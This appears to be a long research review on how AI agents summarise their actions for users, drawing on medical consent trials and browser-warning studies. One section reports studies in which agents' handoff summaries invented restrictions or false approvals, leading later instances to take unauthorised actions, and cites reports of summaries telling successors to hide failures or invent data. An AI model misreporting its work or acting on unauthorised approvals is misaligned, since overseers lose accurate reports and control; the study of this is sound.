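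However, the sample leaves out many of the worst cases. It includes only merged requests from the public collection that both pull request studies used, and Gong and colleagues found that maintainers had merged just 115 of the 406 clear mismatches. The scores are also hard to interpret, because even the lowest for an agent's pull request was 0.7243. Pairing descriptions with the wrong code would show how low real mismatches score, but Ogenrwot and Businge report no such test. When the team behind the formula tried a different embedding model on their own pull requests, it flagged 60.0% of them as mismatches, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-judged sample were correct.

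Omissions are a particular problem for this kind of score. Imagine that the record of an action contains 20 facts and that each fact is a separate dimension with equal weight. If a description repeats *k* of the facts and adds nothing, the cosine similarity is:

√(k/20)

Leaving one of the 20 facts out of a summary gives a cosine similarity of 0.975, whether the missing fact is the colour of a button or that nobody can restore the files. Leaving out ten still gives 0.71. Real embeddings are messier than this, but they aren't designed to give extra weight to the fact that would change a reader's decision.

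In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026) compared an AI model's plain-language versions of 64 German reports on older patients with versions written by doctors. They treated a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more as a sign that a version kept the meaning of the original. The AI versions averaged 0.749 and the doctors' versions 0.767, which the researchers called comparable. But two expert reviewers, who didn't know who had written each version, both found the doctors' versions more complete.

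The AI versions were also about 40% shorter. Longer versions tended to get higher ratings for completeness, and the analysis couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of who wrote them.

### Facts lost in plain language

Rewriting medical texts in plain language is the best-studied parallel to lay summaries of agents' actions. In both cases, a model has to explain technical material to someone who won't read the original. With medical texts, researchers can also compare the rewrite with the full source to find missing facts.

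Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, had six models rewrite 100 abstracts of medical papers at different reading levels and lengths. They used GPT-4 to break each text into links between a disease and some factor, such as a cause, a drug or a complication, and compared the links in the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites kept about half the original links and added new ones amounting to about 10%. Versions for a middle-school reading level lost more links than versions for postgraduates. Even the longer versions lost roughly a third of the links or more.

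Complications and risk factors made up about 24% of the lost links, second only to causes and disease mechanisms. This is worrying for anyone interested in side effects, but the share alone doesn't show that models drop complications more readily than other facts, because the originals may mention them often. Adding instructions aimed at the most common losses barely changed the results for most of the models.

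A summary that loses half the facts may still be a good one. A patient may have no use for a rare genetic mutation mentioned in an abstract, and a plain version that kept everything would be hardly any plainer. Estimates that count only important facts are lower. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 21% of ChatGPT's simplifications of medical text omitted key facts. The models in these studies are also well behind the best current ones, since Chen and Wang ran theirs between March and May 2025.

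Doctors who use AI summaries at work also report omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but when they complained of inaccuracy, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Invented information could still be serious, as when one summary changed a patient's heart-valve disease from "moderate" to "severe".

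The way someone asks for a summary may affect how complete it is. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write plain versions of 20 German hospital letters about heart patients. They produced one set by entering each letter whole and another by entering its four sections one at a time. Twelve doctors rated the results, three to each version. They agreed that the version was complete in 78% of ratings for the whole-letter method and 92% for the section-by-section method.

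The difference had a p-value of 0.055. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 18. This narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result is promising but unproven. The plain versions omitted medication doses only when the model had received the whole letter, which supports the result. However, agreement that the text was correct fell slightly, from 85% to 80%.

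Section-by-section prompting also made the texts much longer. The originals had a median of 287 words, the whole-letter versions 381.5 and the section-by-section versions 866. A patient might welcome the extra explanation, but someone with forty approval prompts to get through probably wouldn't. An agent may still benefit from working through an action's permanence, scope and side effects separately and then writing one short description that covers all three, but none of these studies tested that.

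### Finding the missing facts

Software could try to find facts that a model drops and put them back. Nandiraju and colleagues tested this on 50 rheumatology texts. They had GPT-4 simplify each text, used a separate program to list the medical terms that had disappeared, and had GPT-4 work the terms back in. Restoring every missing term raised the average cosine similarity to the original from 0.847 to 0.916.

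Restoring every missing term partly defeats the purpose of simplifying, so the researchers also asked GPT-4 to choose the three most important ones. Restoring these gave a similarity score of 0.876, against 0.863 for three terms chosen at random, but the random terms did slightly better on a measure of shared words. The researchers concluded that the model's ranking had no clear advantage. But similarity is a poor test of importance, because a vital term and a trivial one can change the score by the same amount.

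Asking another model to check the summary has a more basic problem, which is that AI judges often miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of medical notes in which one note was sound and the other had a single known error. They asked AI judges to score the notes against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of cases when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%.

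Their explanation is that the question "Is anything missing?" gives the model no text to check. Rewording the question or taking votes among several answers didn't help much. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. A version that checked each fact separately detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most of the incomplete notes, and they did especially badly when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

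A search designed for omissions can do better if a person reviews its suggestions. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports a test on 25 hospital summaries written by a model. The system proposed ten possible omissions for each summary, and two clinicians independently assessed all 250. They agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, compared with 12 for a checker based on an AI judge.

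Of the 250 suggestions, 71 convinced both clinicians, 70 convinced only one and 109 convinced neither. So even experts often disagreed about which missing facts mattered. Fox and colleagues found that two AI models agreed little better than chance on the importance of medical details, but agreed considerably more when given written criteria. A checker for agents' summaries would need criteria too, and it would be sensible to start with whether anyone can undo the action, how much it affects and who else will notice. The checker would also need records of the drive or account, since the tool call alone rarely contains this information.

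### Approvals and restrictions that nobody gave

Summaries can also contain rules that nobody set. When a long-running agent runs out of room for its history, it writes a handoff summary. The software then discards most of the history, and a fresh instance of the model continues from the summary. That instance acts on the summary, even though people may never read it.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested three small open models on invented office and coding tasks. Each task had a separate record of which actions the agent could take and which needed approval. In one set of more than 2,000 summaries by two of the models, 1.2% of one model's and 2.4% of the other's stated a restriction that the record didn't support, such as needing approval to publish a document that the agent was free to publish. False approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are probably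 underestimates, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged.

False approvals are the more dangerous error, and they can begin as omissions. In one task, a colleague approved the renaming of a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary mentioned the approval, with a condition attached, but not the withdrawal. When Chu ran the next instance from that summary, it renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with filler, it renamed the folder in none of four. Across two sets of such cases, the replacement reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu combined those sets after seeing the results, and a later set had a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

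The effect of invented restrictions is less clear. In the main planned test, removing them did not significantly affect whether the next instance asked for unnecessary confirmation. Many of the restrictions in Chu's development tasks followed reasoning in which the agent had guessed that an action might need approval. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one limiting this to actions for which the rules or the user's request required approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for necessary approvals hardly changed. The new sentence was accurate because these tasks spelled out every approval requirement. In an office where some requirements are unwritten, it could stop an agent from asking when it should.

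These were small models on artificial tasks, but Chu also cites OpenAI's reports of similar problems in its own training runs. In those runs, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of handoff summaries from one model and 0.27% from another.

### From missing facts to misled readers

Comparing texts can show that a fact is missing, but not that the omission misled anyone. In Martin's case, the agent reported, "I deleted the folder Old drafts." If Martin already knows that the company has no backup, he won't expect to find the files in the bin. Priya might read the same sentence and assume that she can restore her 38 files tomorrow. A description may also state every important fact and still mislead someone who reads only its first line.

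Readers' preferences don't show whether an omission misleads them either. In the study by Reimann and colleagues, 64 older people without medical training rated the AI versions above the doctors' versions, although both experts had found the AI versions less complete. The lay readers' questionnaire covered clarity, language and content, but not completeness, and it didn't test their understanding. Rust and colleagues asked doctors how well patients would understand the letters, but didn't test any patients. To find out whether an omission misleads people, researchers have to give them the description, ask what they expect to happen, and see what they decide.

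## Medical trials on explaining permanence and harm

Medical researchers have run tests of this kind for decades, because consent to a treatment means little if the patient has misunderstood it. The treatment most like an irreversible tool call is probably tubal sterilisation, an operation that cuts, blocks or removes the fallopian tubes to prevent pregnancy. Many people who have it don't realise how permanent it is. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* (Borrero, Mosley and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of women who had had the operation. Nearly half wrongly believed that a further procedure could easily restore their fertility, and over a third thought the tubes would grow back together or unblock themselves after a few years.

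### Teaching people that an operation is permanent

To correct such beliefs, Borrero and colleagues built MyDecision, a website that helps patients understand their options before choosing. It has text, audio and video about the operation, a table comparing it with other contraceptives, exercises on the user's priorities, and questions that check understanding. Users spent an average of 14.36 minutes on it in English and 18.45 minutes in Spanish.

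The researchers recruited pregnant women in Pittsburgh, Knoxville and San Francisco who were considering sterilisation after the birth. All were less than 24 weeks pregnant and had, or qualified for, Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Half, chosen at random, used MyDecision as well as having usual care, and the other half had usual care alone. Everyone then answered "true", "false" or "don't know" to ten statements. Among the 350 women in the main analysis, those who had used MyDecision got 76.5% of the answers right, compared with 55.6% for those who had usual care alone.

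The largest differences were on the two statements about permanence. This table gives the share of women who answered each one correctly, at the start and again in the third trimester:

| What the woman had to know | MyDecision, at the start | Usual care, at the start | MyDecision, third trimester | Usual care, third trimester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor can't easily reverse the operation | 90.1% | 39.3% | 76.0% | 54.4% |
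| The tubes are unlikely to "come untied", grow back together or unblock on their own | 86.6% | 33.7% | 69.5% | 40.9% |

The first comparison is biased in favour of MyDecision because its users answered straight after finishing it, while most of the women in the other group hadn't yet discussed sterilisation with a clinician during that pregnancy. Some of the women not counted in the 39.3% may have answered "don't know", so they didn't all necessarily believe that sterilisation is easy to reverse.

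The second comparison, about four months later, is fairer because roughly 85% of the women in each group had by then received counselling about contraception. On the question about reversal, the gap had shrunk from 50.8 percentage points to 21.6. About half of the shrinkage came from MyDecision users forgetting and half from the other women learning, though the split is approximate because some women missed the second test. Counselling seems to have done less to correct the idea that tubes come untied. The share of correct answers in the usual-care group rose by only 7.2 points, so most of those women still didn't know the idea was false a couple of months before the birth.

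MyDecision users also felt somewhat better informed and surer of their choice. The trial was too short to show whether fewer of them later regretted it.

The everyday name for the operation, having your "tubes tied", may be part of the problem. A woman who hears it could reasonably expect that a surgeon can untie them, or worry that they might come untied on their own. This is only a plausible guess, because the trial didn't compare different names for the operation. The statement about tubes coming untied also mentioned growing back and unblocking, so a woman could get it wrong without thinking of her tubes as tied. A proper test would describe the operation to some women as "tying" and to others as "cutting or removing", then ask both groups whether a doctor could reverse it. The word "delete" carries a similar risk for readers like Martin, who may assume that files go to a bin first.

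### What a shorter form costs

*A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of shortening an explanation, whereas MyDecision worked by adding one. The trial was part of START, a study of whether people with HIV should begin drug treatment early or wait. The researchers randomly assigned 77 clinics to the standard consent form of 5,927 words and another 77 to a concise form of 1,821 words, which had simpler sentences, less repetition, and more tables and bullet points. Right after signing, 4,229 people answered a survey.

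The median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 with either form. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people understood that chance would decide who started treatment early. Of those given the concise form, 80.2% knew this, compared with 82.0% of those given the standard form. After adjusting for differences between clinics, the concise form did better by an estimated 0.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 5.2). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 7.5 points, so the concise form met their standard. But with either form, about one person in five signed without understanding that chance would decide who started early.

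Someone reading 240 words a minute would save about 17 minutes with the concise form. Fewer people found the concise form too long (10.7%, against 19.2% for the standard form), though overall satisfaction was the same. Asian participants scored 1.2 points lower with the concise form. That could be a real drawback or just chance, since there were only 285 of them and the researchers checked several subgroups.

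Shortening the risk section from 616 words to 211 seems to have had another drawback, because it left out a side effect involving other people and a warning about losing future options. Only the longer version mentions that someone at home or at work might notice the medicines and find out about the infection. Both versions explain that the virus may become resistant to some medicines, but only the longer one adds that the patient may then have fewer medicines left for when the risk of disease is high. A comprehension survey can detect such a loss only if it includes a question about the missing fact, so equal scores don't prove that the shorter form was complete.

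At nearly half of the clinics, staff usually spent an hour or more explaining the study to each person, which could have made up for weaknesses in either form. At clinics that always mailed the form before the visit, 86.0% of people understood the role of chance, compared with 77.9% elsewhere. The clinics chose their own mailing practices, so those that mailed the form may just have been better organised. Still, the result fits the idea that people understand more when they have time to read and ask questions, whereas someone looking at an approval prompt usually has only the prompt.

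### "Common", "rare" and numbers

In 1998 the European Commission recommended standard words for how often a medicine's side effects occur. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret such words and whether they prefer numbers. People's estimates were far from the official meanings:

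| Word | Official meaning | Average estimate | Range of individual estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 5% to 100% |
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 58.7% | 10% to 100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 17.6% | 0% to 90% |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10.0% | 0% to 80% |

The average estimate for "rare" is at least a hundred times too high. The ranges also overlap so much that one person's estimate for "rare" can be higher than another's for "common".

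Randomised trials have compared words such as "common" and "rare" with numbers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten trials in which people read a short leaflet about a medicine. Those who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability 35.4 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read a number. For "rare" the difference was 10.1 points. People who saw numbers were also more willing to take the medicine, by 0.90 points on a six-point scale when the side effect was common and 0.39 when it was rare. Even among people who had just read the correct figure, only 9% to 50% repeated it correctly in the trials that reported this.

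All but one of the ten trials used imaginary situations, and none followed up with participants. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a trial with 120 heart patients who were actually taking statins. On average, the patients estimated the risk of a side effect at 34.2% when it was described as "common" and 8.1% when it was given as the equivalent number. For "rare" side effects, the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

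Evidence is mixed on the effect of using a word and a number together. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe a trial of 339 people in which adding a word to the number raised estimates for every side effect tested, although only four of the increases were statistically significant. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* covers two studies of this question, one with mixed results and one that found no effect.

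None of these trials tested phrases such as "many files" or "recoverable for a while", which describe scope and permanence rather than the frequency of a side effect. Like words for frequency, these phrases lack a shared scale, so Martin might take "many files" to mean thirty when the agent is about to delete 214. In the medical trials, words made people overestimate the danger, but a vague word in an approval prompt could mislead in either direction. The agent can usually look up the count and the deadline, so it can write "214 files" or "until 31 March" instead. It will rarely know the probability that someone will need the files again, so it shouldn't invent a percentage for that.

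### Tables of benefits and harms

A true statement can also mislead because of where it appears. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes an advertisement for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also add to antidepressants. The advertisement lists akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, among milder side effects such as headaches and nausea. In the trials that supported the drug's approval for depression, 25% of patients on the drug had akathisia, compared with 4% on a placebo.

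Schwartz and Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page summary built around a table that shows how often each benefit and harm occurred with the drug and without it. In a national trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, either with facts boxes or with the standard text about risks. Of those with the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the people with boxes recognised that this drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of the others. In a companion trial on preventing heart disease, 72% of people with the boxes and 9% of those without them correctly identified how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack.

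These effects are very large, partly because the standard advertisements contained no figures for the benefits. The box therefore changed both the information and its layout. (Schwartz and Woloshin also declare a financial interest, as co-founders and shareholders of a company called Informulary.)

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, isolated the effect of layout. They gave 2,305 people in Britain information about either antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines, with the same facts presented in a table or in ordinary text, and asked twelve questions while the facts were still on the screen. Readers of the table got 79.6% right and readers of the text 69.7%, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change in layout alone.

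The better understanding didn't change people's decisions. Of those who saw the table, 63.4% recommended the treatment for a relative, compared with 61.3% of those who saw the text. That isn't necessarily a failure, because neither treatment was clearly right or wrong.

Layout may help mainly by making facts easier to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues cite tests of three European medicine leaflets in which users found only 75% of the topics they looked for, but understood about 90% of what they found. Users could likewise miss a warning at the bottom of an AI agent's work report, however clearly the agent words it.

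Readers may also need to know why a fact matters. In another trial by Schwartz and Woloshin, with 2,944 people, some facts boxes included a brief explanation about the safety of newly approved drugs. Among people who saw the explanation, 53% chose an older drug over a new one that worked equally well, compared with 34% of those who didn't see it. The line "This folder has one external link" in an approval prompt might also need an explanation, because Martin may not realise that his clients depend on the link.

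### What readers remember

People forget exact figures quickly. Brick and colleagues repeated their questions about six weeks later, without showing the facts again. On the four questions that asked for an exact number, people averaged about 0.1 correct answers. On the other eight, which were multiple choice, people who had seen the table averaged 3.48 correct answers and those who had seen the text averaged 3.20. Guessing would give an average of 1.6.

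Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, is one explanation. According to the theory, a reader simultaneously forms a verbatim memory of the exact words and numbers and a gist memory of what they meant to that reader. Verbatim memory fades faster, and people tend to decide by gist even when they still remember the details. After reading the longest description of the deletion, Martin might soon forget the numbers 214 and 38 but remember that the drafts are gone for good and that some were Priya's.

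Because the two memories form separately, a reader can have the details right and the gist wrong. Martin could remember the number 214 and still think of the whole thing as tidying up. The theory would also explain how a phrase like "tubes tied" could do lasting harm, since a woman who thinks the operation is temporary may not change her mind when she reads a statistic about failed reversals.

The results from Brick and colleagues fit the theory but don't prove it, because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing a number. People also forget gist. The share of MyDecision users who knew that "a doctor can't easily reverse this" fell from 90.1% to 76.0%, even though that is about as close to pure gist as a medical fact can be.

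Agents may still have good reason to include the numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, a small study of Australian medicine leaflets, many people preferred to read about a medicine's benefits without figures, apparently because knowing that the medicine helps was enough. But the trials of "common" and "rare" suggest that numbers also help readers form a more accurate gist in the first place.

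Memory matters more for a work report than for an approval prompt, which the user can see while deciding. A report might say "You can restore these files until 31 March", and the user may not need that date until weeks later. When Brick and colleagues showed people the table again after six weeks, their score went back up to 77.5%. An agent would therefore do better to leave the deadline where the user will look for the files, such as in a note where the folder used to be, than to rely on the user remembering the report.

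### From one operation to forty prompts

The patients in these trials had time to think about one serious decision, whereas a person who supervises an agent may face forty small ones in a day and spend a few seconds on each. Fourteen minutes is reasonable for a decision about sterilisation, but spending that long on each of forty prompts would take more than nine hours. The longest description of Martin's folder takes about ten seconds to read, so reading forty like it would take less than seven minutes.

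MyDecision could also give every woman the same explanation, because the main facts about the operation barely change from one patient to the next. Its designers could refine the wording before anyone relied on it. An agent describes a different folder, recipient or payment each time, so designers can test a template but not every sentence. The closest equivalent to MyDecision may be a short lesson, given when someone first connects an agent to a shared drive, on facts that stay the same, such as whether deleted files go to a bin. The prompts could then focus on what is unusual about each action.

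Patients also get a waiting period, which approval prompts rarely offer. Medicaid rules require a woman to sign the consent form at least 30 days before a sterilisation. The rule exists because US programmes had coerced poor and minority women into the operation, but it also blocks women who have already made up their minds. Borrero and colleagues report that, with this and other barriers, nearly half of sterilisation requests from Medicaid patients go unfulfilled. A waiting period before an agent permanently deletes anything would involve a similar trade-off. Waiting would probably do little harm if the files are old drafts, but it would cause problems if the company has to erase a file today.

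Two other differences suggest that summaries would work less well for an agent's users than for people in medical trials. Trial participants have agreed to read the material and know that questions will follow. They are also mostly reading about harm to themselves, while Martin would have to care about harm to Priya's files. Even in medicine, it is uncertain whether better understanding improves safety. None of the 27 studies that Yang, Wang and colleagues reviewed directly showed that better leaflets reduced medication errors or adverse effects.

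The finding most likely to apply to summaries of AI agents' actions is that many people assume they can undo something unless the description makes clear that they can't. A short sentence can do this, even for a reader with little time. None of these trials repeatedly showed people the same kind of warning, as computers do, so they didn't test whether such a sentence still works on the fortieth prompt.

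## Studies of computer warnings, permission screens and delete buttons

For decades, software designers have used short prompts to ask people to accept the consequences of an action. These prompts resemble an AI agent's more closely than a consent form does, because they interrupt people who want to do something else, appear repeatedly, and disappear after a click or two. Researchers in usable security, the study of how people cope with security features, have measured how often users notice such prompts, what they think the prompts mean, and what they click.

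### Permission screens

In 2011, anyone installing an app on an Android phone first saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and could either accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop, watching them install a coupon app on their own phones. Those 25 believed the interview was about choosing apps.

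Of the 24 people in the attention test, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew the page listed them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked the last time they installed an app. Three of the ten who knew about the permissions but didn't look said they used to read them and had stopped, understandably, since about 90% of apps displayed such a list.

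Survey respondents also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. To be marked correct, an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. Only eight of 302 respondents got all three questions right. Just over half of the answers contained at least one correct option, so many people knew roughly what a permission was about but misjudged its scope.

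The layout probably contributed to this. A large heading gave the general category of each permission, and smaller text beneath gave the specifics. "Directly call phone numbers" appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 31.8% of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35.3% knew that it let the app place calls. In the interviews, one person saw the heading "Personal Information" above a permission to read contacts and concluded that the app could access passwords.

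People also missed effects that the label didn't spell out. "Modify/delete SD card contents" let an app read and change files that other apps had stored on the phone's memory card. Only 44.6% of respondents realised that the app could read those files, and 42.4% that it could change them. The label named the card, but users had to work out what else was on it, just as Martin would have to work out that some of the old drafts are Priya's.

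In another test, the researchers asked each of the 25 people whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. The answer was on the permissions list, but only nine got it right, which is no better than guessing. Most of the apps lacked this permission, and users could work that out from the list only if they knew that Android would otherwise have shown it. An agent should therefore say when an action is reversible, rather than leave people to infer it from the lack of a warning. For example, "You can restore these files until 31 March" is safer than just leaving out the word "permanently".

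In the survey, 56.7% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions, though only five of the 25 people interviewed could describe such a case. Two of those five had done very badly when asked to explain permissions, so refusing an app isn't good evidence of understanding either.

Felt and colleagues recommended that permission screens describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan", and omit warnings about harmless permissions. They didn't test these changes. They also hoped that the few users who understood permissions could protect everyone else by writing reviews, since six of the 25 participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles. That could work for an app that millions of people install, but there would be no earlier reviews of an agent's deletion of one user's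 folder.

### Agreeing out of habit

People bring habits from one kind of prompt to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Fewer users agreed when the wording was polite or when the buttons made clear that the decision was voluntary. The effect of politeness was surprising because psychologists had found that polite requests make people more willing to agree.

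They attribute this to people having learned from software to accept licence agreements without reading them. The more a dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it, and the polite versions looked less like one. More than half of the users took under eight seconds, too little time to read the whole notice. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro found a median time of six seconds in the installation logs of about 2,500 people shown real licence agreements.

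Those people may have had little reason to read. Sauro points out that someone who wants the software has to accept the licence and can't negotiate its terms. Martin has more choice, since he can narrow the deletion or have the agent archive the folder. But if the prompt looks like every other box with an "Allow" button, he may respond to it the same way.

A company that shows an unnecessary prompt doesn't bear all the harm it causes. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme, 2011) describes each false alarm as a negative externality, a harm that falls on others, because it uses up attention that other warnings need. If a calendar app asks Martin to confirm every meeting, he may have less patience for a warning that an agent is about to delete his colleague's files.

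### Browser warnings

It would be easy to conclude that warnings never work, and laboratory studies up to about 2010 gave that impression. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked it against 25.4 million real warnings in the browsers Firefox and Chrome. Users had agreed to share data about how they used the browser, so the researchers could count how often people continued past a warning:

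| What the browser warned about | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| A site that may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| A site that may trick visitors into giving away information | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A connection that the browser can't verify as secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of five of the six types. The exception was Chrome's warning about unverified connections, known as an SSL warning, which people continued past 70.2% of the time. This warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often it means only that the website's owner has set up the site badly. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings were false alarms, so the 70.2% includes cases where people were right to continue.

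Part of the gap between the browsers comes from how often they repeated a warning, rather than from its wording or appearance. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a particular site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. If Firefox remembers the choice, that person continues past one warning out of two (50%), compared with nine out of ten (90%) in Chrome.

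Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, tested the effect of design by putting a copy of the Firefox warning into Chrome. The share of warnings that people bypassed fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. The researchers estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the original gap between the two browsers, including the likely effect of another Firefox dialog that they hadn't copied. Adding a drawing of a policeman to Chrome's own warning made no useful difference.

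In a later experiment, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015, *Improving SSL Warnings*) separated the effect of wording from that of visual design. They replaced technical terms such as "security certificate" with plain language about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. They also made a new layout with a bright blue button for the safe choice and the option to continue hidden behind a link marked "Advanced". People turned back 30.9% of the time with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new text in the new layout.

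After Chrome adopted the new version for everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. But most users saw at most one such warning a month, so this is weak evidence of how people would respond to a prompt that appears forty times a day.

The plain wording didn't help people's understanding much. In a separate survey, people read the text of a warning and chose between two possible results of ignoring it while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over getting harmful software on their computer, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. That was still no better than guessing. Respondents also chose what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% of those who saw the new text correctly chose bank statements, while 65% chose "All of the above",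 which included documents on their own computer.

The blue button therefore changed what people did without helping them much to understand why. That may be acceptable in a browser, where turning back is nearly always the safer choice, but it would suit an agent's approval prompts less well. Martin may have good reasons to delete a folder permanently, and a design that steers everyone towards "Refuse" would stop him as often as it stopped someone making a mistake. He needs to understand the particular deletion, and the designs tested in the browser experiments were much less successful at helping people understand a warning than at steering their choices.

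They do suggest putting important facts in the message itself, because few users open further details. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of SSL warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". If the only mention of Priya's files is behind a "Learn more" link, Martin almost certainly won't see it.

### Why people stop looking

Akhawe and Felt found that in 47% of the cases where people continued past Chrome's SSL warnings, they did so within 1.5 seconds. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read six words. If Martin clicked that quickly on the longest description of his deletion, he would read "Permanently delete the folder Old drafts" but not the number of files.

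Chrome users also bypassed the most common SSL error, an untrusted certificate issuer, faster and more often than rarer ones. They continued past 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, though the errors also differ in other ways. For example, an expired certificate may surprise someone who has visited the same site for years without trouble.

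In psychology, habituation is a weaker response to something a person meets repeatedly. According to the theory that Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) use in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, the brain forms a model of a warning when it first appears and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention. The person doesn't decide to ignore the warning, so telling people to be more careful may not prevent habituation.

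For the same reason, people may not notice when a warning changes. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people rapidly dismissed the same dialog many times before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. If thirty-nine prompts read "Move to the bin" and the fortieth reads "Permanently delete" in the same box, many people could miss the difference.

To see how habituation develops over several days, the researchers scanned the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day, five days in a row, and tracked their eyes at the same time. Each person saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day, among images of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed. These gained a symbol or a red background, jiggled, or grew larger as they appeared.

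Activity in areas of the brain that process images fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes also stopped at fewer points per viewing, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

The changing warnings held attention better. The published estimates imply that, with each repetition within a day, people made about 0.31 fewer of these stops on an unchanging warning and about 0.20 fewer on a changing one. People still habituated to the changing warnings, but roughly a third more slowly. Changing the appearance didn't improve the overnight recovery.

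The researchers then ran a three-week experiment, because fewer eye movements don't prove that anyone would make a worse decision and people in a scanner have nothing at stake. Participants installed apps on their own phones and saw an average of 4.74 permission warnings a day. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower for those whose warnings changed appearance, and that group still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. The university's announcement, BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), puts the benefit at "20 percent more of the time". The experiment was too short to show whether the benefit would last through a year of daily prompts.

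Random variation would also be a problem for agents' prompts, because a red background that appears on one prompt in four, whatever the action, can't also signal that a deletion is permanent. It seems better to keep routine prompts plain and few, and to give irreversible actions a distinct appearance. This design differs from the one in the experiments, and it would work only as long as irreversible actions were rare enough for that appearance to stay unfamiliar.

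### Which copies "delete" deletes

Even someone who reads the word "delete" carefully may be wrong about what will happen, because the effect depends on the product and on who owns the file. On an iPhone that syncs its photos through iCloud, deleting a picture also removes it from the owner's other synced devices, though it stays in a "Recently Deleted" album for about a month. In Google Drive, removing someone else's file only takes it out of the user's own view, but when the owner permanently deletes a shared file, everyone loses it.

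For *"If I press delete, it's gone"*, Murillo, Kramm and colleagues (2018) interviewed 22 people and held focus groups with seven experts on deletion to study what people expect when they delete something online. They found two main views of how online deletion works. Some people thought only about the screen and considered an item gone once it disappeared from view. Others also considered, in varying detail, what happened out of sight, for example to copies on a company's servers.

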